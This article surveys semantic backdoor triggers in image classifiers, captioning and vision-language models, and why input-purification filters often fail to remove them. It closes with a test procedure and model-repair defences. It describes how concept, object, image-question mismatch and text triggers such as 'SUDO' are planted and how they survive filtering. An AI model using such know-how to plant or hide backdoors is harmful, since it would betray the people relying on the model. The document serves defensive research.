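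*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic backdoors by inputs that are natural but lie outside the model's task. For example, a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, might put all pictures from some unrelated group into one of those classes. The whole image is then foreign to the task, unlike a picture of a green car. Berta and colleagues nevertheless count racing stripes, physical objects and combinations as related forms. In all of these forms, an unedited photograph can activate the backdoor.

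### Added patterns with the same name

Some papers call a trigger "semantic" when it is a pattern added to the image. One example is the faint cartoon overlay that Yu and colleagues call "Semantic Blended". A filter can treat the cartoon as a disturbance and try to recover the clean photograph underneath. Yu and colleagues conclude that their method works "even when the backdoor trigger contains semantic content". One of their cartoons shows a blue elephant, but the experiment doesn't show what the filter would do if the trigger were a real elephant in the photograph.

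*3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "semantic" in yet another way. Its "semantic domain" means the features that a network computes internally. The attack extracts such features from harmless images and hides them in other images as small changes to the pixels, so the trigger is still pixel-level.

Even surveys are inconsistent in how they separate patch triggers from semantic triggers. Abbasi and colleagues, for example, discuss glasses frames under both. Readers of a claim about semantic triggers should therefore check how the researchers made the test images.

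Edited photographs are harder to classify. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes an attack on federated learning that uses an image-editing model to make people appear to wear black sunglasses. The pixels have been altered, but the sunglasses fit the face and lighting as real ones would. The important question for a filter is whether real sunglasses also activate the backdoor. In face-recognition experiments by Wenger and colleagues, models trained on photographs with sunglasses or bandanas pasted in responded to real ones about as often as to pasted ones. A backdoor planted with edited pictures can therefore have a semantic trigger, and a tester can check for one by photographing the real object.

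### The argument and a simple estimate

The filter g can defeat a pixel-level trigger by turning the triggered image T(x) back into something close to the clean image x. A semantic trigger is better described as a set S of images, such as all photographs of cars with racing stripes. A photograph in S usually has no clean original for g to recover, because the car already had the stripes when someone photographed it.

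Designers build or tune the filter g so that g(x) stays close to x for ordinary images, at least in the respects that matter to the model f. If the images in S are ordinary, g(x) will be close to x for them too, and the filter will usually leave the model's answer unchanged, which for these images is the attacker's label t. The same argument applies to autoencoders, diffusion models and any other filter that reproduces ordinary images faithfully.

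A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let v be the share of triggered images in which the concept remains visible after filtering, and let a be the share of those on which the backdoor activates. Then

attack success rate ≥ v × a

If v is 90% and a is 95%, the attack succeeds on at least 85.5% of triggered images. The rate could be as high as 95.5% if the backdoor also activates on all of the 10% in which a person can no longer make out the concept.

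These numbers are invented, and the accuracy of the result depends on the measurements that replace them. The tester must measure v on images that contain the concept, because a filter that preserves 90% of images in general may preserve small stripes much more or less often. The tester must also measure a after filtering, because a backdoor that responds to 95% of original photographs may respond to a smaller share of redrawn ones.

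By the same formula, if a stays at 95%, a filter would have to hide the concept in about 95 of every 100 images that show it to bring the attack success rate down to 5%. Such a filter would no longer preserve that part of the content.

Some evidence comes from the face-recognition study, in which Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them and added noise to imitate a poor camera. These distortions are also the simplest filters. With sunglasses and bandanas as triggers, attack success remained high even when the distortion had visibly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary faces. With some other objects, attack success and accuracy fell together. A defender could not have found a setting in either case that stopped the attack and kept the service working. A filter that repairs the image after blurring it would presumably preserve the sunglasses even better.

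Abbasi and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that simple input filtering is often ineffective against semantic triggers because these triggers fit the patterns of natural data. The researchers cite no measurements to support this.

The argument is weaker if the backdoor depends on an object's exact appearance rather than its kind. *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) used masks and sunglasses as triggers in a model that classifies hair colour. Black and white versions had significantly different attack success rates, although the kind of object, its position and the amount of poisoned data stayed the same. The experiment did not test a filter, but it suggests that a filter that shifts colours could lower the attack success rate even if it leaves the sunglasses visible.

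How much can survive, and at what cost a filter could prevent it, depends on how the concept relates to the model's task.

### When the task needs the concept

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) includes an attack on captioning models, which write short descriptions of photographs. The trigger is a concept such as "dog", and the model inserts a fixed phrase into the caption whenever a photograph clearly shows a dog. A separate classifier scores how strongly each training image shows the concept, and an image gets the phrase in its caption only if it scores above a threshold.

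A captioning service has to recognise dogs. If a filter hides the dog well enough to stop the backdoor, the caption will not mention the dog either, so each prevented attack causes a captioning error. In the notation above, the share of dog photographs whose captions correctly mention the dog can hardly exceed v, while the attack success rate is at least v × a, so raising v improves both the service and the attack.

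The filter could try to redraw the dog so that it is still a dog but no longer activates the backdoor. This might work if the backdoor was trained on pictures of one animal, but probably not if it was trained on many photographs of different dogs, because that training taught the model to respond to whatever the dogs had in common. A filter might weaken a small dog in the background enough to keep it below the backdoor's activation threshold, but the model is also more likely to leave such a dog out of the caption.

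In tests by Shen and colleagues, the concept trigger kept working behind an autoencoder that stopped most pixel-level attacks.

Combinations are no easier to filter. To break up a trigger made of two people, the filter would have to remove or disguise one of them, but the model is supposed to recognise both. Lin and colleagues made their poisoned pictures by joining parts of existing ones, but they also trained the model on joined pictures with correct labels so that it would learn to ignore the joins. Smoothing the joins is therefore unlikely to disable the trigger.

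### When the concept is irrelevant to the answer

Sunglasses do not determine who someone is, so a filter for a face-recognition service could, in principle, find them in every photograph and repaint the area. This would stop the attack without removing anything the service is meant to report.

People often wear sunglasses in photographs, so an ordinary filter has no basis for removing them. The defender would first need to know that they are the trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for finding which accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, triggers a backdoored network. The method's top five candidates included the right accessory 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search. A defender who erased all five candidates from every photograph would therefore still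 have missed the trigger in about a quarter of cases.

Removing the accessory that acts as the trigger can also remove information the service needs. A filter that removes sunglasses has to generate the eyes behind them, and those eyes may not resemble any particular person's. The attack would fail, but poisoned accuracy could still be low.

This problem is hard to avoid with faces, because the best triggers sit on the parts of the face that the model uses to identify people. Wenger and colleagues found that earrings worked poorly because they sit at the edge of the face. Moving the earrings to the middle of the face with image-editing software raised their success rate from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses to the neck lowered their success rate from 99% to 81% and reduced the model's ordinary accuracy from 100% to 90%. In another network design, sunglasses at the neck still worked every time,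 but ordinary accuracy fell to 82%.

A filter has a better chance of removing the trigger when it is an object beside the main subject. Wenger and colleagues give the example of a plant that makes a model misclassify the coffee cup next to it. Two of the filters described earlier, BDMAE and TRIM, look for regions that change the model's answer when repainted. If repainting the plant changes the answer back to "cup", such a filter could remove the trigger even if no one knew in advance that it was a plant.

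BDMAE also relies on the repainted region looking different from the original. Its masked autoencoder was trained on ImageNet photographs, which include many plants, so if some leaves remain visible, it may paint the rest of the plant back in. TRIM may remove the cup from a harmless photograph. The approach therefore suits a model whose input photographs have a large main subject and whose possible triggers are separate, smaller objects.

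### When the concept lies outside the task

In 2017, Liu, Xie and Srivastava used printed fours as backdoor triggers. Printed fours are ordinary images in most settings but unusual among handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained only on handwriting disabled the backdoor almost completely.

A narrowly trained filter can therefore stop a semantic trigger. The argument that semantic triggers survive filtering depends on the triggered image resembling the filter's training data, which it didn't here. A diffusion model trained on a broad collection of images, including printed pages, would probably leave the printed 4 unchanged, so the trigger could pass through this newer, more capable filter even though the old one stopped it.

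The definition by Berta and colleagues suggests that this situation may be common. They point out that an attacker has good reason to choose inputs with little or no overlap with the task, because any overlap would lower the model's ordinary accuracy. This is a reason for a defender with a narrow task and enough clean images to train the filter on those images alone.

Even a narrowly trained filter may let a trigger through, however, because an autoencoder can accurately reproduce inputs far from its training data, as Bouman and Heskes showed. The filter must also do more than distort the image. When Berta and colleagues gave their backdoored classifiers unrelated pictures that were not part of the backdoor, the classifiers often assigned those to the class that the attacker had extended too. In many models, that class behaved almost like a general category for things outside the task. A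 filter that blurs a foreign object beyond recognition may therefore leave it foreign enough to get the attacker's label. The filter would have to turn the object into something that resembles an ordinary input for the task.

Poisoned accuracy is undefined when an image has no correct label. A printed 4 should still be labeled 4, but a classifier for animals and vehicles has no correct label for an orchid. A tester can still measure how often the model gives the attacker's label and compare this with a model that has no backdoor. In Berta and colleagues' experiments, models without backdoors gave that label at about the rate expected by chance.

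### Better filters may let more semantic triggers through

These cases suggest that filters that preserve meaning better should also preserve semantic triggers better. Much of the progress in filters has come from restoring content that older designs destroyed. SemPurify, for example, describes each image in words before blurring it, using a vocabulary built from the 10,000 most frequent tags. If "dog" is the trigger, the description would probably include it, and the image generator would then draw a dog.

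The results for cartoon overlays are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues blended random noise into photographs at twice the strength of the cartoon, yet SemPurify removed the noise more reliably. On CIFAR-10, road signs and Imagenette, the attack success rates were 1.2%, 0.2% and 0.3% for noise, compared with 2.4%, 5.3% and 6.1% for the cartoon. Recognisable structure may therefore be harder for the filter to remove. A simpler explanation is that a cartoon has large areas of even colour, which survive blurring better than noise does. ZIP, which uses no description of the image, also let through more cartoons than noise on road signs and Imagenette.

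Clean accuracy is an imperfect guide to which semantic triggers survive a filter, because a filter can preserve most content but lose the detail that acts as the trigger. A racing stripe on a car in a 32-by-32-pixel image may be only a pixel or two wide. An autoencoder can drop it with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and clean accuracy will barely change because the model recognises cars without stripes.

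Choosing a filter for general use only by its clean accuracy and its results on pixel-level triggers is still risky. A filter scores better on these tests if it preserves content, and its score does not fall if that content includes a semantic trigger.

### Common and rare concepts

Attackers who use a common concept run a greater risk of discovery. Shen and colleagues set the threshold for their concept to poison a chosen share of the training images, and tried shares from 1% to 10%. If the model is later used on photographs similar to those in training, the strange phrase should appear in roughly the same share of ordinary captions. Even at 1%, a tester who read a few hundred captions would probably see it.

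A backdoor triggered by a rare concept is much harder to notice. The 30 green cars in CIFAR-10 make up at most 0.06% of its images. If a test set of 10,000 images had the same proportion, a backdoor that misclassified every green car would cause six errors and lower the accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. That drop is too small to reveal the backdoor, although someone who checked the errors one by one might notice that six green cars had been classified as birds.

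Similar objects can also activate the backdoor by accident. When the volunteers in the face-recognition study put on 26 other accessories, more than half activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, with hats and headbands among those that activated it most often. The same accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor less often, about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. Wenger and colleagues traced this to three volunteers who wore ordinary glasses in the clean training photographs. Without those three in the training data, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

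An attacker can reduce accidental activations of the backdoor by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects to the training data. Adding photographs of five other bandanas made these activations much rarer but did not eliminate them. Wenger and colleagues conclude that a physical trigger should be unusual enough to avoid accidental activations but common enough not to attract attention.

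Further training may also erase a backdoor sooner if its trigger is a common concept. In federated-learning experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the green-car backdoor faded faster than the striped-wall one. They suggest that green cars were closer to the other participants' photographs, so those participants' updates were more likely to overwrite the backdoor.

A filter trained on the task's own images learns to preserve what is common in them, so it is more likely to destroy a rare concept, the kind that ordinary testing tends to miss. A general-purpose filter, trained on a broad range of images, does not offer the same protection. It may preserve a trigger that is rare in the task but common elsewhere, such as a printed digit among handwritten ones, even if the tester's own images never contained it.

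## Testing a filter on semantic triggers

In 2017, an autoencoder disabled the backdoor triggered by printed fours. In 2025, Shen and colleagues tried the same kind of filter on triggers found in everyday photographs, and it failed. Their experiment directly tests whether a semantic trigger survives filtering, but it omits several measurements that a defender would need.

### Dogs behind an autoencoder

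Shen and colleagues planted their captioning backdoor in two open vision-language models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and BLIP-2. The main trigger was dogs, and the inserted phrase was "bad model with backdoor injection". The captioned photographs came from Flickr8k, Flickr30k and COCO. They used a third model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, only in their work on a different attack, which makes a model name the wrong object.

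To build the classifier that scores photographs for the concept, the team first listed 100 common concepts from COCO captions. They used CLIP to rate how well each concept fitted each photograph, then trained the classifier to predict those ratings using features from the captioning model's own image encoder. They set the threshold so that the highest-scoring 1% of training images got the phrase.

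For comparison, they planted five backdoors with pixel-level triggers. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA without a filter.

| Backdoor | What the attacker adds to the image | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | A white square in the corner | 99.6% | 81.8% | 55.5% |
| Blended | A faint second picture over the whole image | 96.1% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Shadowcast | Changes too small to notice | 84.1% | 85.5% | 88.6% |
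| AnyDoor | Noise over the image or around its edges | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VLOOD | A patch, with training and test images from different collections | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Concept | Nothing | 100% | 95.8% | 100% |

In BLIP-2, the concept trigger worked on 83.0%, 100% and 96.2% of test images from the same three collections.

Shen and colleagues then passed the test images through an autoencoder of the 2017 type. They report that all five pixel-level attacks "collapse", while the concept trigger remains effective on all three datasets. They show the filtered success rates in a chart but don't give the percentages in the text.

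So a filter strong enough to stop five pixel-level triggers can still let a semantic one through. The paper doesn't compare different filter strengths, so the experiment doesn't show that every setting would fail. The paper also doesn't specify the width of the autoencoder's narrow layer or the images used to train it.

Shen and colleagues also don't report caption quality after filtering. They measured it without a filter, using scores such as CIDEr, which compares a caption with several written by people. On COCO, the backdoor lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score from 137.8 to 118.0. Without the same score for filtered images, a defender can't tell whether the autoencoder left the photographs almost intact or made the captions useless. If the captions were already poor, the defender could hardly use a stronger setting.

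The concept trigger's success rates probably come from few photographs. Shen and colleagues tested only images above the score threshold, and give the example of 30 such images in a test set of 1,000. If all 30 activate the backdoor, the measured rate is 100%, but a true rate of 90.5% would produce the same result one time in twenty. Some concepts may have had even fewer images. The rate for "woman" on Flickr8k was 85.7%, which would match six successes out of seven.

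The threshold also means that the test images showed the concept unusually clearly. A small dog at the edge of a picture might activate the backdoor less often, and the autoencoder might remove it.

The team that designed the attack also chose the filter, and tried only one. Their paper cites the diffusion filter ZIP as an example of image purification, but they tested neither ZIP nor a filter that masks and repaints regions. The tag-guided SemPurify appeared almost a year later, and Yu and colleagues tested it only on added patterns and distortions.

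A diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs would probably redraw the dog. The masking filters BDMAE and TRIM rely on changes in the model's answer, but hiding almost any object can change a caption. A defender who knew the attacker's phrase could check for the phrase instead, but would then hardly need the filter. TRIM also skips large regions, which probably often include the dog in photographs chosen for their high dog scores.

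Some concepts are probably easier to filter out than others. Shen and colleagues also used descriptive words as triggers in BLIP-2. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 87.2% of test images for "grainy", 100% for "yellow" and 35.7% for "curved". *Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers*, a workshop paper, found that both concrete and abstract concepts can activate a backdoor. A filter that removes noise would presumably smooth a grainy photograph, and might stop that trigger without harming the content. A tester who tried only "grainy" would then greatly overestimate the filter's effectiveness.

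A filter could also weaken a backdoor while leaving the dog recognisable, because activation depends on how closely an image resembles the training images. When Shen and colleagues planted backdoors using Flickr8k alone and tested them on COCO, the dog trigger worked on 62.5% of qualifying photographs and the skateboard trigger on 100%. Filtering changes images differently from switching datasets, so these figures don't predict a filter's effect, but they suggest it could vary a lot between concepts.

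### Concept triggers in image classifiers

In *C^2 ATTACK*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) planted concept triggers in image classifiers built on CLIP and reported clean accuracy after filtering as well as attack success. They gave the attacker's label to the training images that scored highest for a concept, without editing the images. In one illustration, the concept is water, and a backdoored model labels a duck on a pond as a boat.

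They tested an autoencoder and ShrinkPad. Each entry below gives clean accuracy / attack success rate, in per cent.

| Filter | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8 / 100 | 83.6 / 96.4 | 74.5 / 93.6 |
| ShrinkPad | 92.1 / 100 | 78.2 / 94.3 | 72.4 / 84.7 |
| Autoencoder | 86.2 / 98.8 | 74.1 / 93.9 | 69.7 / 80.6 |

The autoencoder cut the success rate of an ordinary patch trigger to between 2.1% and 3.1% on the same datasets. Its best result against the concept trigger was a 13-point reduction on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy also fell by 4.8 points. The drops in clean accuracy show that these filters were strong enough to affect the classifier's predictions. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder lowered clean accuracy by 11.6 points and attack success by only 1.2.

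However, the CIFAR-10 result has a serious flaw. Hu and colleagues used "airplane" as both the trigger concept and the attacker's label. The images that score highest for "airplane" are probably mostly photographs of aeroplanes, which a classifier without a backdoor would also label "airplane". Some or even most of the 98.8% may therefore be correct answers. Hu and colleagues report no success rate for a clean model, which would have settled the question.

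The other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, may not have this problem. The paper says "airplane" was the trigger in every experiment, but the unfiltered scores for these two datasets are identical to those it lists elsewhere for the concepts "back" and "horse". If those were the real triggers, these results are better evidence that concept triggers survive filtering.

A trigger can survive an autoencoder without being semantic. Hu and colleagues also tested Refool, a pixel-level trigger that imitates a reflection in glass. After the images passed through the autoencoder, Refool still succeeded 95.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, 75.1% on CIFAR-100 and 78.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Reflections are common in photographs, so an autoencoder that reproduces photographs well may reproduce reflections too.

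### Physical objects, and a filter that worked

Physical triggers are harder to test because they can fail even without a filter. Abbasi and colleagues note that they work well under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. If sunglasses activate a backdoor in 70% of photographs taken from the side, and in 65% of the same photographs after filtering, the filter has reduced the trigger's success rate by five percentage points, not 35. Testers therefore need to measure the unfiltered rate for each viewpoint.

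Of the work discussed so far, Wenger and colleagues' experiments with blur, compression and noise come closest to testing a filter, but they didn't include restoring the face after distorting it.

The autoencoder that stopped the printed fours was trained only on handwriting. Shen and colleagues probably got the opposite result because an autoencoder for captioning would normally be trained on photographs that include dogs.

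A tester could check this explanation by training two autoencoders of the same design, one on a varied collection of photographs and the other on the same collection with the dog photographs removed. If only the second stopped the dog trigger, the difference in training images would be the cause. The second autoencoder would also distort dogs in harmless photographs, so it would suit a service that never needs to recognise them, such as one that reads meters.

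### When the trigger is a mismatch between image and text

A filter that checks only the image cannot recognise a trigger that also depends on the user's question. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to give an answer chosen by the attacker when the image and question don't match. One of their pictures shows a cat in a green tie. The backdoored model answers "green" when asked about the cat's tie, but "Bomb" when asked about the dog's tie.

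The image filter receives the same picture in both cases and has no access to the question. If it preserves the cat, the question about a dog still activates the backdoor, and if it turned the cat into a dog, the question about a cat would activate it instead. Making the animal unrecognisable might prevent both activations, but would also make ordinary questions about the animal impossible to answer.

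Zhong and colleagues tested four vision-language models on two question-answering datasets, adding one poisoned example for every 20 clean ones. They created mismatches by changing a word in the question or by editing the picture. The attack succeeded at least 99.2% of the time with changed questions and 91.0% to 98.6% with edited pictures. Models without a backdoor never gave the attacker's answer.

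In these rates, an image-question pair counts as a success if any of several wrong words or edits activates the backdoor, which makes a high rate easier to reach. If each attempt worked half the time, independently of the others, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. A tester should also report the success rate per attempt, as Zhong and colleagues did for some of their models.

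The team also measured how often the backdoor activated by accident when the image and question matched. With fewer poisoned examples, one for every 50 clean ones, the rate was at most about 1% when the trigger was a mismatched object. When the trigger was a mismatched colour, it reached 6.8% in one model.

An image filter might increase this number. Zhong and colleagues warn that an attacker could activate the backdoor by tampering with a robot's camera so that it shifts colours. A purification filter that shifts colours could do the same by accident. If it made a red bus look orange, an honest question about the red bus would no longer match the image. Anyone testing a filter for a vision-language model should therefore measure activations on matching pairs before and after filtering.

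Testing a filter on one type of mismatch is not enough, because models trained to react to wrong colours usually ignored wrong objects, and vice versa. When models trained on one type were tested on the other, the highest attack success rate was about 21%. Zhong and colleagues tried two defences, neither of which was an input filter: a warning in the model's instructions and further training on clean data. Most attack success rates stayed above 90% despite these defences.

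### Filters for text

Text filters have a similar weakness because they must preserve what the user means. Two common designs are word removal, which deletes words that look out of place, and paraphrasing, which rewrites the whole text.

Word removal can use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of n words, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the language model gave word i after reading the words before it. The filter deletes each word in turn and recalculates the perplexity. If deleting a word lowers it by more than a set threshold, the filter removes that word for good.

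Suppose a user's question has six ordinary words, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and an attacker has put "SUDO" in front, with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The perplexity of all seven words is about 37. If the other probabilities stay the same, deleting "SUDO" lowers the perplexity to 10, while deleting an ordinary word raises it to about 46, which makes "SUDO" easy for the filter to detect and remove.

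This method is unlikely to detect a trigger such as the word "dog" in a question about a picture of a cat. "What color tie is the dog wearing?" is about as natural as the same question about a cat, so deleting "dog" should not lower the perplexity much.

Zhong and colleagues tested several text triggers, so we can compare how well the triggers work before filtering. The success rates below cover four models and two datasets. The last two columns are predictions based on how the filters work, not measurements.

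| Text trigger | Success without a filter | Word removal | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "SUDO" at the start | 100% | Should remove it | Should usually remove it |
| A single Chinese character in an English question | 100% | Should remove it | Should usually remove it |
| A few symbols placed where they disturb the sentence least | 99–100% | May miss them | Should usually remove them |
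| The style of the Bible | 60–86% | Should leave most of it | Should remove it if the new style is plain |
| A word that contradicts the image | 99–100% | Should leave it | Should leave it |

The style trigger is hard to eliminate by removing words because it is spread over the whole sentence, so deleting one old-fashioned word leaves the others. Paraphrasing seems better suited to it, but an attacker who knows which paraphraser the defender uses could choose that program's usual style as the trigger. The filter would then add the trigger to harmless questions.

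A paraphraser can rewrite the question about the dog's tie as "The dog has a tie on. What colour is it?", but it still has to mention the dog. The same applies to a backdoor that responds to any question about a particular company. If a paraphrase left out the company, the user would get an answer to a different question.

The style trigger's success rate is lower even without a filter. A rate of 65% after paraphrasing is within the range that Zhong and colleagues measured with no filter, so it would not show that the filter helped. A test of a text filter should compare the same questions before and after filtering, and people or a trusted model should check that their meaning has not changed. Names, quotations and computer code need separate checks, since rewording can ruin them.

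### A test procedure

The tester needs a model with a known semantic backdoor and a clean model trained in the same way. The result applies to this test backdoor and may not apply to an unknown one in the model that the filter will protect, so the test is worth repeating with several trigger concepts, such as a large object, a small one, a colour and something rare in the task's images.

The photographs of the trigger concept should be real and unedited, and come from a variety of sources and viewpoints. The tester also needs similar photographs without the concept. If the trigger is a dog and most of the dog photographs were taken in parks, the comparison set should include parks without dogs. Otherwise, a backdoor that responds to grass would look like one that responds to dogs.

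#### Check whether the concept is still visible

A trusted detector first scores each photograph for the concept, before and after filtering. If no ready-made detector exists, the tester can build one with a method that Hu and colleagues used to select their poisoned images. It starts with 50 images that show the concept and 50 that don't. An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, f(x), and a simple linear classifier finds the boundary between the two groups. If c is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the images with the concept, the score is

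s(x) = f(x)·c / ‖c‖²

A higher score means the image shows the concept more strongly. Hu and colleagues computed f with the kind of encoder they were attacking, but a tester should use an unrelated one, because a backdoor could distort the features.

The detector should also be independent of the filter. SemPurify's tagging network, for instance, would probably assign the same tags to the filtered image even if a person could not recognise the object. Any detector may make mistakes on filtered images, so people should check a sample.

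#### Compare four groups

The tester then measures how often each model gives the attacker's output when the concept is present and when it is absent. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports success rates with and without the trigger, using 200 triggered and 200 clean samples per task. One of its attacks, called "semantic misclassification", makes a model describe a dog as a boat. The name refers to the attacker's output, so it doesn't show that the trigger is semantic.

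Here is an invented result for a classifier that labels green cars as birds, using 300 photographs in each group.

| Model | Filter | Green cars labelled "bird" | Other cars labelled "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Off | 96% | 1% |
| Backdoored | On | 82% | 2% |
| Clean | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Clean | On | 3% | 2% |

The filter alone makes the clean model classify some cars as birds, so about 79 of the 82 percentage points come from the backdoor. The same control in Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment would have shown how many of the "airplane" answers were correct.

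Attack success alone doesn't show why the filter reduced the rate. The earlier estimate used v, the share of photographs in which the concept stays visible, and a, the success rate on those. Adding b, the success rate on the rest, makes it exact:

attack success rate = v × a + (1 − v) × b

Suppose 270 of the 300 filtered photographs still show a recognisable green car, and 243 of these activate the backdoor. Of the other 30, 3 activate it. So v and a are both 90%, b is 10%, and the attack success rate is 246 out of 300, or 82%.

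Two filters can produce the same attack success rate but differ greatly in quality. One might lower v to 45% and leave a at 90%, while another leaves v at 90% and lowers a to 45%. If b is close to zero, the attack success rate is about 40% with either filter. The first filter gets there by hiding the concept in more than half of the photographs. The second keeps it visible in 90% of them and disrupts the backdoor's response to it, so it is much more useful if the service has to recognise green cars.

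The tester should also measure poisoned accuracy. For a captioning model, a good measure is the share of dog photographs whose captions mention the dog correctly and don't contain the attacker's phrase.

#### Vary the strength

The tester repeats all these measurements at several filter strengths, including zero, and plots attack success against clean accuracy, with one point per strength. A useful filter has at least one point with high clean accuracy and low attack success. If both fall together, the filter is probably stopping the attack only by destroying the input's content.

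*BadDet+* (2026), which presents an attack on object detectors, includes a similar test with JPEG compression. Stronger compression reduced attack success only modestly, and mostly at settings that already harmed normal detection. A test at only one compression level could have missed this.

The test should plot a separate clean-accuracy curve for images that contain the concept. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy on a rare concept such as green cars would hardly show in the overall curve.

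A small change to the trigger can also change the curve completely. *Checkerboard* (2026) used a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels, and JPEG compression at quality levels from 50 to 85 cut the pattern's success rate on CIFAR-10 to below 1%. But a slightly coarser version still succeeded 88% to 98% of the time after the images went through a filter that removes fine detail. These are pixel-level triggers, but size probably matters for semantic triggers too, so large and small dogs should have separate curves.

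After choosing a strength, the tester should measure the filter again at that strength on new photographs. The best of ten settings on one set of images will often look better than it really is, because its high score is partly due to chance.

#### Use enough photographs

A test with no activations doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no activations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

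p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without an activation | Rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A backdoor that doesn't activate in 300 trials could still respond to about 1 photograph in 100. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 dog photographs a day might have 100 activations a day, and an attacker who can submit 100 different photographs would have a 63% chance that at least one works.

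The formula assumes independent trials, but 300 frames from one video of the same dog aren't independent. Rotated and cropped copies of a few photographs, like the car pictures that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, aren't either. A tester can use such a set to check whether a backdoor tolerates rotation, but learns much less about whether it responds to other cars.

For a rare concept, even 300 photographs may be hard to find. CIFAR-10, for example, has only 30 green cars. If a filter stopped the attack on all of them, the attack's true success rate could still be almost 10%. In such cases, taking new photographs is better than making more copies of the old ones.

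## What to do when the trigger may be semantic

A filter that preserves what an image shows will probably preserve a semantic trigger too, so a defender who suspects one needs another defense. A defender who has the model's weights and some clean images can try to repair the model. One who has the training data and the training recipe can compare the model with others trained the same way. A defender who can only submit images has weaker options, and there are almost no measurements of how well they work.

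### Repairing the model with Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense

The usual way to repair a model is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean images. This often leaves the backdoor in place because clean images don't activate it, so the training does little to change it. Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD) adds a penalty aimed at the backdoor. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*.

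PGBD works on activations, the numbers that a network computes internally for each image. Images of one class tend to have similar activations. A trigger moves an image's activations away from those of its own class and towards those of the attacker's class. The defender has no triggered images and can't observe this movement, but can estimate its direction from clean ones:

1. Use an existing tool, Neural Cleanse, to infer the attacker's class t.
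2. Run clean images through the model and average the activations f(x) for each class c. This average is the class's prototype, P_c.
3. Subtract one prototype from the other to get the direction from class c to the attacker's class, V_c = P_t − P_c.

On models with known triggers, the estimated direction agreed closely with the true one in the last layers before the output. Fine-tuning then minimises

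L = L_o + λL_s, where L_s = (∇L_p · V_c) / (‖∇L_p‖ ‖V_c‖) and L_p = ‖f(x) − P_c‖²

Here L_o is the ordinary classification error and λ sets the penalty's strength. The gradient ∇L_p points from the prototype of the image's class towards the image's activations. L_s is therefore the cosine of the angle between the image's offset from its class average and the direction to the attacker's class.

Suppose the prototype for stop signs is (0,0) and the prototype for speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, is (4,0). A stop sign with activations (1,1) is shifted partly towards the speed-limit prototype and has a penalty of 0.71, while one at (−1,1) is shifted partly away from it and has a penalty of −0.71. Fine-tuning changes the weights to lower the penalty, which weakens whatever pushes stop signs towards speed-limit signs. The defender hopes this also weakens the push from a trigger that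 was absent from the fine-tuning data.

The whole process needs about 5% of the training data and takes less than half an hour on one graphics card. Amula and colleagues tested it on face-recognition models that each identify ten celebrities, with sunglasses, a face tattoo or a mask as the trigger. Each entry gives clean accuracy / attack success rate, in per cent. The four methods listed between plain fine-tuning and PGBD also repair a model using clean data.

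| Repair method | Sunglasses | Tattoo | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 / 86.2 | 78.4 / 72.1 | 69.2 / 99.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 98.3 / 74.5 | 92.3 / 31.9 | 73.1 / 21.1 |
| NAD | 70.4 / 40.4 | 84.6 / 18.5 | 28.1 / 0.0 |
| I-BAU | 90.5 / 82.9 | 82.9 / 23.6 | 72.7 / 59.0 |
| FT-SAM | 89.4 / 26.0 | 92.3 / 9.2 | 75.9 / 48.2 |
| MCL | 33.3 / 38.1 | 40.4 / 2.4 | 21.1 / 9.6 |
| PGBD | 71.7 / 5.0 | 86.5 / 2.4 | 63.5 / 3.3 |

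PGBD is the only method that reduced the success rate of all three attacks to 5% or less. For sunglasses, however, the repaired model misidentified 28% of ordinary faces, up from 7% before the repair. FT-SAM kept 89.4% accuracy, but a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The two repaired models are very different, even though a combined score that weights accuracy and blocking attacks equally gives PGBD 0.86 and FT-SAM 0.83. A door lock would need PGBD's low attack rate, while FT-SAM might be better for a photo album because it misidentifies fewer ordinary faces.

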